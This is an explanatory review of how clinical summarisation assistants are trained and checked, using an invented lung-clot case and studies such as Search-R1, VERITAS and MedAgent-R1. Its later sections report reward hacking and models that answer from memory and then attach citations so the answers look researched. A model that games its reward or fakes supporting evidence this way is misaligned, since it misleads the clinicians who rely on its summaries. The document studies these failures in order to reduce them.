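# Training language-model assistants to summarise clinical information faithfully

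## Clinical summaries, their errors and how assistants are trained

Clinical summarisation means condensing what clinicians have said or written about a patient into a shorter text that someone else can act on. Doctors and nurses do it at every shift change and every discharge. In the past few years, hospitals and clinics have begun to use assistants built on large language models to write the first draft. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one word, or part of a word, at a time.

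Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* that a summary has to fit the needs of its intended audience, so somebody has to define its purpose first. A night nurse and a family doctor need different things from the same forty notes, but both need fidelity. A summary has fidelity to the degree that it contains only what its source supports, keeps what matters, and preserves any uncertainty the source expresses. The source is whatever the summary was made from, such as notes, test results or the transcript of a conversation.

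### Three products and their sources

An AI scribe turns a recorded consultation into a draft clinical note. According to KFF Health News, a phone records the visit with the patient's permission, and the software drops the small talk and arranges the rest as a note, which the doctor later reviews and signs. Medical Economics (2026) lists the usual sections: the main complaint, the history of the present illness, a review of symptoms by body system, and the assessment and plan. Most scribes now also suggest billing codes. Cleveland Clinic's *Less Typing, More Talking* reports that the clinic's scribe also produces an after-visit summary for the patient.

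The source for these notes is speech, so if a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and says nothing about it, the transcript does not record the examination. The doctor who signs the note, the patient, and every clinician who later opens the chart rely on it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, stress the clinicians who open the chart later, because later readers assume that somebody observed the findings in a signed note.

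The second product drafts the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened between admission and discharge. Other parts of a discharge summary often follow a template, but Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, describe this one as a narrative in the clinician's own words. The draft is based on the notes from the stay, which hospitals have supplied to models in different ways. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested an early tool from Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records. The tool summarised each eligible note of more than 500 characters, merged those summaries day by day, listed what had changed from one day to the next, and wrote the final draft mostly from those lists. The model that wrote the draft therefore worked from summaries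 of summaries. This was a workaround for models that could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and newer models have made it unnecessary. *MedAgentBrief*, a newer pipeline that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, takes in all the signed physician notes from the admission and sends its draft to the attending physician overnight.

Stanford University (2026) describes a Stanford draft of this kind, which opened with one line on what brought the patient in, gave a high-level overview of the stay, and then covered each diagnosis in turn. The attending physician edits the draft, but the person who depends on it most is usually a doctor outside the hospital who never met the patient during the stay. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* calls the discharge report the main means of communication between inpatient and outpatient care, and says it directly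 affects medication safety, follow-up and readmission.

An overview of a long record helps a clinician who is about to see a patient and has years of notes to get through. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* describes ChatEHR, which Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) built at Stanford. It loads the patient's record into the model's context window, the text a model can take in at one time, and the user picks the types of data and the range of dates. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a system at Duke that instead searches one patient's record in several steps and links each claim to the note or result behind it. Epic's outpatient tool selects recent notes automatically unless the clinician chooses them by hand, and it stops at thirty notes or 24,000 characters (around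 4,000 words), according to a trial-registry entry that Syfrah (2026) reproduces. Its summaries are for the clinician's own use, and the system does not currently store them in the chart, so nobody signs them, although they may well shape what the clinician thinks to ask.

The thirty-note limit affects what fidelity means, because the source is the text the software gives the model, which may be only part of the record. A summary can be completely faithful to those thirty notes and still omit information from the rest of the record.

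### One invented case and four kinds of error

The following case is invented, and so are all the summaries of it. A hospital admits a patient with a possible clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism). She goes home on day 7, by which time her record holds forty notes. Between them the notes contain ten facts:

1. The patient is a 71-year-old woman who came in with sudden breathlessness.
2. The admitting doctor thought a lung clot possible, and no later note settles the question.
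3. The first CT scan was too blurred to read.
4. The team started a blood thinner, apixaban, on day 1.
5. The team stopped the apixaban on day 3, after she bled from the stomach. (Critical)
6. Her haemoglobin, a measure of how much oxygen the blood can carry, fell to 9.1 grams per decilitre on day 3 and then held steady.
7. She has type 2 diabetes and continues to take metformin.
8. She lives alone.
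9. She had a second lung scan on day 6, and its result is still outstanding. (Critical)
10. She has an appointment at the chest clinic in two weeks.

A faithful hospital course for her family doctor might read:

> A 71-year-old woman came in with sudden breathlessness and a possible lung clot. The first CT scan was unreadable. She took apixaban from day 1 until day 3, when the team stopped it because of a stomach bleed. Her haemoglobin fell to 9.1 and then held steady. The result of a second scan, from day 6, is not back yet. She is due at the chest clinic in two weeks.

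This leaves out the diabetes and the fact that she lives alone. Some clinicians would want both in.

A fabrication is a statement that nothing in the source supports. Much of the literature calls this hallucination, and Small and colleagues call it confabulation.

> A 71-year-old woman came in with a possible lung clot. The team stopped her apixaban on day 3 after a stomach bleed, and an endoscopy showed a small ulcer. The result of a second scan is still pending.

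None of the forty notes mentions an endoscopy. Doctors often look into the stomach after a bleed, so the claim is plausible and the error is easy to miss. Real examples are similarly plausible. Fox and colleagues, in *One note in three*, describe a telephone consultation that a commercial scribe wrote up with findings from a physical examination.

Labelling guidelines need a rule for what counts as support. Those in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) allow summaries for patients to include general medical advice, such as contacting their doctor if symptoms get worse, even if the hospital's notes don't contain it. They have a separate label for medically incorrect statements, regardless of what the notes contain.

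An inaccuracy is a statement that contradicts the source. Shah and colleagues give the example of a laboratory value reported as 5.0 when the record has 3.5. They distinguish this from hallucination, or fabrication, such as mentioning a procedure that the record does not document.

> A 71-year-old woman came in with a possible lung clot. The team stopped her apixaban on day 3 after a stomach bleed, when her haemoglobin fell to 7.1. The result of a second scan is still pending.

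The record has 9.1. A reader who believes 7.1 will think she lost much more blood than she did, and may wonder why nobody gave her a transfusion.

An omission is clinically important information in the source that the summary leaves out.

> A 71-year-old woman came in with sudden breathlessness and a possible lung clot. The first CT scan was unreadable. The team started apixaban on day 1. She is due at the chest clinic in two weeks.

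Every sentence in this summary is true, yet it is probably the most dangerous of the four. A family doctor who reads it may well renew the apixaban for a woman who bled on it, and has no reason to look for the missing scan result. By Small and colleagues' standard, a good hospital course is both complete and concise, so even an excellent one leaves out most of the record. Under the definition, only missing information that is "important" counts as an omission, so somebody has to judge what is important.

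Hardened uncertainty occurs when a summary presents a possibility in the source as fact. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) derived the term by comparing notes with transcripts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. For example, a clinician tells a patient "i think you've got a little contusion" and the note records a definite diagnosis.

> A 71-year-old woman came in with a lung clot. The team stopped her apixaban on day 3 after a stomach bleed. The result of a second scan is pending.

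The only error is the missing word "possible". But the diagnosis may now be copied from one of her records to the next, and the next doctor who considers a blood thinner will weigh the risk of another bleed against a clot that nobody has confirmed. Summaries can also present plans as completed and options as decisions. *One note in three* includes a heart tracing that was recorded as done when reception had yet to arrange it, and a choice between two antibiotics that was recorded as two prescriptions.

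These errors require different checks. A checker can see that the haemoglobin of 7.1 is wrong from one line of one note. To be sure that the endoscopy was fabricated, the checker has to read all forty notes and find no record of it. To find the omission, the checker also has to read all forty notes, with no suspicious sentence in the summary to start from, and then judge what mattered.

### How fine-tuning works

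The simplest way to change what an assistant writes is to change its instructions, or prompt. Small and colleagues spent six weeks testing wordings, settings and worked examples on the records of patients they had recently treated. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. It continues the training of an existing model and alters its weights, the numbers that determine which word the model is likely to produce next. Fine-tuning has three main forms, which developers often use one after another.

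Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The developer collects pairs, each consisting of a source and a reference summary, which is a clinician-written summary that serves as the model answer. For each pair the training procedure goes through the reference summary word by word, looks up the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to raise it. With *x* for the source and *y*₁, *y*₂, … for the successive words of the reference, training minimises

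−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

a sum that is small when the model finds every word of the reference likely. All words count alike in that sum. In the invented case the word "possible" is a single term among about sixty, with no more weight than any "the", although the meaning of the diagnosis hangs on it. The method also takes the reference as correct. If the physician put in something that she learned at the bedside and nobody wrote down, the model gets practice in asserting things that its source does not support.

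Preference training starts from comparisons. For one source there are two outputs, and a person or a program has marked one of them as better. An older version of the method trains a separate model to predict these choices and then uses its predictions as a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and adjusts the assistant from the pairs themselves. Write *y*⁺ for the better summary, *y*⁻ for the worse, *p* for the model in training and *p*₀ for a frozen copy of it from before this stage. DPO minimises

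−log σ( β [ log *p*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] ).

Each fraction measures how much more likely a summary has become since training began. The function σ maps the difference between them to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls as the better summary becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

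What a model learns this way depends on how the two outputs differ. If one is the hardened summary above and the other is the same text with "possible" restored, they differ only in that word, so the training signal targets the error. If the better summary is also twice as long, the model may mostly learn to write longer summaries. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization* applies preference training to clinical summaries, guided by the detection of unsupported statements.

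In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own summaries, often several for the same source, instead of learning from example answers. Each summary receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. This lets the model find good summaries that no clinician wrote, but what it learns depends heavily on the reward. For example, a reward that only deducts a point for each unsupported statement would give a perfect score to "A 71-year-old woman came in with sudden breathlessness", and also to the omission summary. Gaining reward in this way, without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure, is called reward hacking.

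For some tasks, a program can compute the reward by comparing the output with a known answer. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. For example, if the question is on which day the team stopped the apixaban and the correct answer is day 3, a program can mark any other day wrong. A summary of the hospital course has no single right answer, so a grader has to read and score it.

### Judges in place of physicians

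Physicians are the obvious graders, but grading takes them a long time. Small and colleagues gave each reviewing physician ten minutes with a patient's record before rating began. At that pace, reading the records for ten thousand outputs (not a large number for reinforcement learning) would take one physician more than forty weeks of full-time work, not counting the time to score the summaries. Comparing outputs with a reference summary is faster, but it works only for old cases. Lin and colleagues note that there is no reference at the point of use, because the reference is the document the model is meant to write.

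Developers therefore use a judge, a language model prompted to score another model's output. The judge receives the source, the summary and instructions, such as to flag every statement that the source does not support, and returns a verdict or a number. Fox and colleagues write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that judges have become the standard check on AI scribes because they make evaluation affordable at the scale on which scribes operate. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* uses a "jury" of several judges in place of physicians' fact-checking. A judge can screen finished notes, pick the better of two summaries for preference training, or supply the reward in reinforcement learning. In the two training roles, the judge's errors affect what the assistant learns, so if the judge fails to notice that a scan result is missing, training does not push the assistant to include it.

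People disagree about how much training can improve the fidelity of clinical summaries. Some think fidelity is hard to train because anyone who checks a summary can check only part of what makes it faithful. Others think developers can train it well enough by breaking a summary into short claims and checking each against the source. A third view is that the clinician who reviews and signs the summary should deal with any errors that training cannot prevent.

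## The case that fidelity is harder to train than retrieval

Retrieval means deciding to search a record or library and returning the passages that bear on a question. An assistant that works on patient records often has to both retrieve and summarise, and developers can train either behaviour with the same methods. The argument that fidelity is harder to train, even if retrieval is not easy, rests on how the two are marked. A program can check with little effort, and as often as a developer likes, whether an assistant found the right passages, but nobody has an equally good way to check whether a summary is faithful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes the general point that verifiable rewards have worked best where a program can check the output directly, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against tests.

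### Marking a search

In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes each search query between two markers. Software detects the markers, runs the query and inserts the results into the text, then the model continues writing. The log therefore shows whether the assistant searched, what it searched for and what came back.

Checking whether it returned the right notes takes labels, which means that somebody has gone through the record beforehand and marked the notes that bear on the question. In the invented case of the woman with a possible lung clot, suppose that three of her forty notes record the end of her apixaban: notes 17, 18 and 22. A doctor asks the assistant when the team stopped the drug, and it returns notes 4, 17, 18, 25 and 31. Recall is the share of the relevant notes that it returned, and precision is the share of the returned notes that are relevant:

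recall = 2/3, precision = 2/5.

Many papers combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1, which here comes to 1/2.

A program can list every mistake behind these numbers. The assistant missed note 22 and wrongly returned notes 4, 25 and 31. A developer who opens note 22 might find that its author wrote "DOAC held", using the abbreviation for apixaban's drug class, and could then add similar examples to the training set.

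The answer, day 3, is the easiest part to mark. Programs can even mark some cases where the right response is to give no answer. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a training environment for agents that query health records, checks the values, units and records in an answer against a reference. When the record cannot answer the question, the agent has to return an empty value, and its log has to contain evidence that information needed to answer it is missing. If an assistant were asked what this patient's endoscopy showed, it could earn its reward by looking for an endoscopy and reporting that there wasn't one.

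### Training on the answer alone

Search-R1 uses only the last of these checks. Jin and colleagues gave open models of 3 and 7 billion parameters questions with short known answers from two public collections. The model reasons in writing, searches Wikipedia if it chooses to, reads the three passages returned, and repeats this until it answers or runs out of turns. It earns 1 if its answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise, without anyone labelling passages or demonstrating a good search.

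Across seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431, against 0.304 for a model of the same size that was given passages from a single search but no extra training. Reinforcement learning without search reached only 0.276. The retrieved passages sit in the same stretch of text as the model's own words, and the average fell to 0.343 when the model was trained on those passages as well as on its own words. The model also searched more often as training went on, although it was not directly rewarded for searching.

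Most of the later work uses a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which turns marks into updates by comparing several attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its weight in the update is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose the assistant attempts the apixaban question five times and two attempts give the correct answer, day 3. The rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.55. Each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.10 and each wrong one about −0.73, so training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

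If all five attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, even if one attempt found two of the three notes. *KnowGPO* (2026) reports that most search agents still train on a single right-or-wrong mark at the end. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), Huang, Hou and colleagues tried to reward partial progress too. They built 14,000 questions by chaining together facts whose supporting Wikipedia passages they already knew, so a program could check after every search how many of the needed facts the model had evidence for. A 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for its answer had an average F1 of 51.25 on seven question sets. Also crediting each search for the new evidence it found raised the average to 54.34. Shuffling the same credits among different attempts gave 52.22, so much of the benefit came from crediting the right search.

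Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to hospital data in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*. They used real, de-identified records in FHIR, the standard format for exchanging health data. Their agent fetches entries from a patient's record, runs short programs over them and answers within six turns. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 77% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for the best earlier result, from OpenAI's o4-mini with prompting alone. The two systems differ in more than their training, so some of the gap may come from the tools. A judge model graded the answers, but it was given the known answer to each question, which makes grading much easier.

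### The same checks on a summary

Suppose a developer now gives the assistant the same forty notes and asks for a summary of the hospital course. The obvious reward is a comparison with a reference summary, but it soon fails. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which deals with long answers drawn from several web pages. They write that many standard rewards assume a "unique target" that the output either matches or doesn't. That assumption suits mathematics and short answers, but a long answer can be right in many ways.

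The invented case shows that the assumption can fail badly. If the reference is the faithful hospital course given earlier, and the assistant reproduces it with only the word "possible" missing, the summary now says the patient has a confirmed lung clot. An exact-match reward gives this summary 0, but it also gives 0 to every faithful summary that isn't identical to the reference. A softer reward could use F1 over words, which measures how much the wording of the two texts overlaps. The summary missing "possible" would then score above 0.99, while a faithful summary in a doctor's shorthand, with "?PE" for "possible lung clot", would score much lower because it shares far fewer words with the reference. Training on F1 would therefore reward the model for copying the reference's phrasing and hardly at all for keeping its uncertainty.

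A better reward would score content, but someone would first have to decide which content the summary needed. For the retrieval question, a note is relevant if it helps to establish when the apixaban was stopped. "Summarise this admission" provides no such test. The invented case came with a list of ten facts, two already marked as critical, but a real record has no such list, and clinicians may not agree on one.

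Expert labels are also much more reusable in retrieval. Once somebody has written down "day 3", a program can mark any number of attempts against that answer without further expert work. One pass through the 14,000 questions in Huang and colleagues' training set, with five attempts at each, produces 70,000 attempts, which can all be marked using the same 14,000 answers. But a physician's verdict on a summary applies only to that summary. Reinforcement learning produces new attempts at every step, and the next one may fix one error and introduce another. A physician can write a reference summary once, but the program then has to decide whether a differently worded summary agrees with it, which is the problem that the word count failed to solve.

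Omissions from a summary are even harder to mark. In the retrieval example, a program found note 22 by comparing the returned notes with the labelled ones. The dangerous summary in the invented case contains only true sentences, and no comparable check reveals that it omits the end of the apixaban course.

Developers can ask a judge for an overall score instead. Wang and colleagues found that such scores were unstable for long answers. The same answer got different marks when scored repeatedly, and the ranking of different answers often disagreed with people's. GRPO amplifies this noise. Suppose the assistant writes five equally good summaries, and a judge that marks out of ten gives them 8, 7, 8, 7 and 7 by chance. The formula subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so the weights are +1.10 and −0.73, and training responds to these chance differences as strongly as it did to right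 and wrong answers about the apixaban. Random errors like these slow learning but tend to cancel out over enough examples, whereas a consistent preference, say for longer summaries, persists and invites reward hacking.

### A checklist in place of the known answer

Wang and colleagues' method, RioRAG, applies verifiable training to long answers by building a checklist for a program to mark them against. For each question, it retrieves web pages, has a model extract short factual statements from every page, and merges the duplicates to form the checklist. The reward is the share of the checklist that the answer covers, with a deduction once the answer passes a set length. The method needs no reference answers, and the researchers trained on 10,000 questions from a public collection after discarding the human-written answers.

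On LongFact, a test of long factual answers, RioRAG covered 72.8% of the expected facts, compared with 62.8% for a model trained with direct preference optimisation. On a second test, its hallucination score was 20.9, compared with 27.8 for the preference-trained model. The reward did not penalise unsupported statements, so the lower hallucination score was a by-product, perhaps because an answer of limited length that includes more facts from its sources has less room for anything else.

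This is real evidence against a strong version of the view, that long texts resist this kind of training altogether. It is weaker evidence about hospital records, because RioRAG still uses a question to select the relevant statements. It also counts every item equally. If the ten facts of the invented case were the checklist, the dangerous summary would cover five of them: the patient's presentation, the possible clot, the unreadable scan, the start of the apixaban and the clinic appointment. A summary with the presentation, the possible clot, the end of the apixaban, the fall in haemoglobin and the outstanding scan would also cover five. Both would earn the same reward, but only the second would stop a family doctor from renewing the drug. A developer could give the critical facts more weight, but somebody would have to decide which facts are critical.

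### Retrieval is less tidy than it looks

The recall calculation assumed that somebody had already labelled notes 17, 18 and 22. To be sure that no other note mentions the end of the apixaban, that person had to read all forty, which is the same work that makes omissions slow to find. Huang and colleagues avoided this work by starting from known facts and building questions from them. That works for Wikipedia, where a public database already lists the facts. It could also work for the parts of a patient's record that hospitals store as structured entries, such as laboratory results, but free-text notes have no such database. Knorr and colleagues used a benchmark of 2,931 questions from clinicians, but their server held the records of only 100 patients. Labels made for one hospital's records may also not work for another's, since two hospitals can store the same clinical fact in different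 kinds of entry or in different fields.

Relevance labels for real records are probably scarce, which weakens the case that fidelity is harder to train than retrieval, though perhaps not by much. Neither Search-R1 nor Knorr and colleagues' reward used relevance labels. Training their models required only an answer, which a clinician can often supply by looking up one value. A shortage of labels therefore hampers training less than it hampers diagnosing the assistant's errors, such as repeatedly missing notes that say "DOAC".

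Retrieval can also be easy to mark without being solved. On 1,200 questions that Huang and colleagues set aside for analysis, their best method raised the average share of the needed evidence that the model found from 27.5% to 32.0%. The model found all the evidence for 167 questions and none for 551. Because this was a small model facing deliberately complicated questions, we can infer little from these results about how a leading assistant would do. But they do show that a model trained with a clean reward can still fail at most of a task.

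Much clinical work falls between the two cases. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) describes an agent that starts without seeing the patient's record, must uncover the evidence step by step, and then chooses a first treatment. Its reward is based on decision processes that the researchers reconstructed from clinicians' notes. A program can check some of the agent's work, but the notes record what one team did, which may not be the only defensible choice.

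### Right answers with unsupported reasons

A more serious complication is that rewarding right answers trains a model to find them, but not necessarily to report honestly what it found. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* warns that checking only the final action can reward a model for reaching the right answer by a method that would fail if the case changed. Two groups have measured how far models trained this way depart from their own evidence.

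In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined whether Search-R1 and two similar systems wrote queries that followed from their preceding reasoning, made proper use of search results in the reasoning that came next, and gave final answers supported by their last piece of reasoning. On questions that need facts from several pages, a judge found 82% of Search-R1's queries well motivated, but only 56% of its reasoning steps faithful to the passages it had just retrieved. A variant with an extra reward for correct formatting answered about as many questions correctly, but scored only 24% for using the passages. That variant often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had read. Skipping this discussion is a milder fault than misreporting the results, so the low score probably makes distortion look more common than it was.

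Their remedy, VERITAS, adds two small terms to the Search-R1 reward:

reward = correct answer + 0.05 × use of the passages + 0.02 × answer supported by the reasoning.

To score the use of passages cheaply, Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 verdicts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They added the new terms only after a first round of training on answers alone, because including them from the start had slightly lowered accuracy. With both terms, the score for using the passages rose from 0.608 to 0.693, and the score for supported answers rose from 0.808 to 0.870. Exact-match accuracy rose from 0.431 to 0.445 with both terms and to 0.447 with the first term alone.

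The rise to 0.693 should carry less weight because the model that measured it also supplied the reward during training, and an assistant can learn to write what a particular model scores highly. The accuracy figures don't have this problem, but they improved only slightly. On one of the harder question sets, the score for using the passages rose only from 0.349 to 0.356. Still, the experiment gives no sign that using evidence faithfully has to reduce accuracy.

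The second group, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), got a much starker result in a medical setting. In *MedAgent-R1*, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical examination questions by searching clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of research papers. Before answering, the model writes a short evidence summary in which each claim cites a numbered search result. The researchers began every version with supervised fine-tuning on examples already filtered for support, then compared several rewards. They count a claim as fabricated if it has no citation or if none of the results it cites supports it, which is stricter than asking whether anything in the source supports it. Completeness is an F1 score against the claims that three physicians thought a good evidence summary should contain.

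| Training | Correct answers | Fabricated claims | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Then reward for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Then full reward, without the gate | 75.0% | 12.8% | 74.2 |
| Then full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding correct answers alone improved the model's examination performance but nearly doubled its rate of fabrication. Chen and colleagues think the model was answering from memory and then attaching citations so that the answers looked researched. They tested this by replacing the search results with results from other questions. Accuracy fell by about 17 points for the model trained with the full reward but by only 5 for the model trained on answers alone, which evidently relied little on its searches.

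The gate in the table is a rule that a correct answer earns nothing unless the evidence holds up. A separate model scores how well each claim follows from its own citations, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every claim scores above 0.7, the support term *s* is the average of the scores. If any claim falls short, *s* is −0.5. Leaving out two smaller terms, for relevant searches and for keeping their number down, the reward is

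*R* = (1 if the answer is correct and *s* > 0, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × *s*.

If a correct answer has two claims that score 0.9 and 0.8, *s* is 0.85 and the reward is about 1.43. If the second claim scores 0.3 instead, the reward drops to −0.25, although the answer is still correct and the other claim is still sound. With a plain average, the good claim would have made up for the bad one.

The scorer was imperfect, catching 84% of the unsupported claims in 200 labelled pairs. But the fabrication figures came from a different model, GPT-5.5, and two physicians who checked 300 of the claims found a similar gap between the two versions, at 29.9% and 5.2%. The sample deliberately included extra suspect claims, so the gap is much more informative than the individual rates. The use of a separate model and the physicians' check make this result more secure than the VERITAS one.

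MedAgent-R1 offers evidence both for and against the view that fidelity is harder to train than retrieval. It is good evidence that fidelity does not automatically come with retrieval, since a developer choosing on accuracy alone between supervised fine-tuning and the reward for correct answers would have picked the version that fabricated nearly twice as often. But once the reward included support for each claim, fabrication fell to less than a third of its starting rate, and accuracy did not fall. Completeness also rose, although the reward did not include it. These improvements should have been much harder to achieve if the strongest form of the view were right.

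A model can answer an examination question about which drug suits a textbook case from its training, without reading anything, but it needs the patient's record to establish which day a particular woman stopped taking apixaban. For questions like the second, rewarding the right answer is nearly the same as rewarding the model for finding the note, so the incentive to make up support afterwards is probably weaker. That incentive would return for questions about a record that have a likely answer, such as whether a patient with a suspected lung clot received a blood thinner.

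Most summarisation, however, is harder to train than the task Chen and colleagues chose. Their evidence summaries answer a question, which determines what is relevant. Each claim cites the passage that should support it, so the scorer checks the claim against a short text instead of forty notes. Chen and colleagues warn that the scorer may miss misleading emphasis and omitted caveats. In a hospital course, the omitted caveat may be the word "possible" or the fact that a scan result is still pending.

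### The missing comparison

A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same patient records with the same effort, one on questions with known answers and the other on summaries. Physicians who did not know which version they were reading would then mark both behaviours. None of these studies does this. Knorr and colleagues trained retrieval from patient records but did not ask for summaries. Chen and colleagues rewarded one model for both correct answers and supported claims, but they used examination questions and did not set out to measure which was harder to improve.

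Huang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. After they rewarded the model for finding evidence, it found more, but there was little sign that it used the evidence better. When the old and new versions were compared on questions where they had found equal shares of the evidence, the new version did not answer consistently better. However, the questions in each group differed between the two versions. The added reward was also only for searching, so the result shows that training a model to find evidence need not improve how it uses that evidence. It does not show how the model would have responded to an equal effort to train use.

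The claim that fidelity is harder to train than retrieval is therefore an inference from how people can mark the two tasks. There are good grounds for saying that fidelity is harder to mark, because a summary has no single right output, no given list of contents, and no label that can be reused to mark the next attempt without extra work. These results don't show whether the same amount of training would improve fidelity less than retrieval if both were marked equally well.

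## The case that fidelity can be trained claim by claim

People who think developers can train fidelity agree that no program can mark a whole summary the way it marks "day 3", but they think a judge can check the summary claim by claim. A hospital course is a string of claims, which are statements short enough to check on their own. A judge can check "the team stopped the apixaban on day 3" against the notes about as easily as it can check the answer to a question. If a judge can settle each claim with a yes or a no, the verdicts add up to a score that reinforcement learning can use as a reward.

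### Scoring a summary by its claims

The score combines two shares:

claim precision = (claims in the summary that the source supports) / (all claims in the summary)

claim recall = (claims in the source that the summary conveys) / (all claims in the source)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the measures from the retrieval example, with claims in place of notes. Fabrications lower precision and omissions lower recall. If the ten facts of the invented case serve as the source's claims, four of the summaries discussed so far score as follows:

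| Summary | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful hospital course | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The same without the word "possible" | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Omission summary | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "A 71-year-old woman came in with sudden breathlessness" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A reward that only deducted points for unsupported statements gave full marks to the omission summary and to the single sentence. F1 scores both well below the faithful hospital course. Dropping "possible" lowers F1 by 0.11, whereas it barely changed the word-overlap score. The error counts twice because the summary adds an unsupported claim and omits the one in the source. This assumes a judge that treats a clot and a possible clot as different claims.

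Splitting also means the marking can be reused, because the list of the source's claims, like the stored answer "day 3", stays the same no matter how many summaries the model writes. A judge still has to check each new summary, but can do so without a physician.

### Rewarding support alone

An older approach scored the whole summary at once and looked only at whether the source supported it. It relied on entailment: a source entails a statement if anyone who accepts the source has to accept the statement. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to summarise BBC news articles in one sentence. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the article entailed the summary, and the reward was

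*r* = (1 − α) log P(article entails summary) + α log (*p*₀/*p*),

where *p* is the probability of the summary under the model in training and *p*₀ its probability under the starting model. The second term penalises drift. Roit and colleagues included it because a model rewarded only for entailment might copy sentences from the article, or say very little.

Copying was a minor problem. With a small penalty (α = 0.1), the classifier accepted 95% of summaries from a model of 11 billion parameters, up from 64%. The share of the summaries' words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, and the copied stretches stayed very short. Omission was a more serious problem. A model of 220 million parameters ended up writing summaries half as long as the reference. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries from the largest model where the classifier's verdict had changed during training,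 mostly from rejected to accepted. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a time or a place.

Human raters still thought the largest model had improved. They judged 57% of its summaries fully supported, up from 27%, and found that more of them covered what was important in the article. A one-sentence news summary can probably leave out a time or a place, but in a hospital course the time may be the day a drug was stopped.

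The gap between the classifier's 95% and the raters' 57% is also a reason for caution. Roit and colleagues found that the classifier often accepted small additions that were not in the article, in one case a man's correct job title. A clinical judge with good medical knowledge could likewise accept a plausible endoscopy that the source does not mention.

### The Oracle Health experiment

Claim recall is meant to remove the incentive to say less. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) reward it alongside claim precision in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*. They work at Oracle Health, which sells electronic health records, and they trained a model to turn a doctor-patient conversation into a SOAP note, named for its four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan.

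The data came from 1,000 conversations, of which they kept a fifth for testing. Before training, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted a list of claims from each conversation and stored it. Then each training step ran as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, wrote three notes for one conversation.
2. GPT-4o split each note into claims.
3. A scoring tool called DocLens, which also relied on GPT-4o, checked the note's claims against the conversation and the stored claims against the note.
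4. The note's F1, multiplied by ten, became its reward.
5. GRPO subtracted the average reward of the three notes from each one and used the difference as that note's weight.

Suppose the three notes have F1 scores of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.71. Their rewards are 8.0, 7.4 and 7.1, which average 7.5. The weights are therefore +0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, so training favours the highest-scoring note. The procedure required no reference notes and no separate model to predict preferences, and it ran on a single graphics processor. The model's instructions stated that its notes would be scored by F1 and that its goal was to maximise that score.

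On the conversations kept for testing, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899, recall from 0.646 to 0.692 and F1 from 0.732 to 0.782. The improvement carried over to ACI-Bench, a separate collection of doctor–patient conversations that the model had not seen in training, where F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.788. A variant that gave no reward for notes with an F1 below 0.6 reached nearly the same scores after two passes through the training data instead of three.

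Unsupported claims fell by roughly a third, from about 16% of the claims in the notes to 10%. Missing claims fell by only about an eighth, from 35% to 31%, although F1 weights the two equally. The stored list doesn't mark which claims matter, so some of that 31% may be detail that no good note would include, and it isn't possible to say how many of the missing claims were omissions in the clinical sense.

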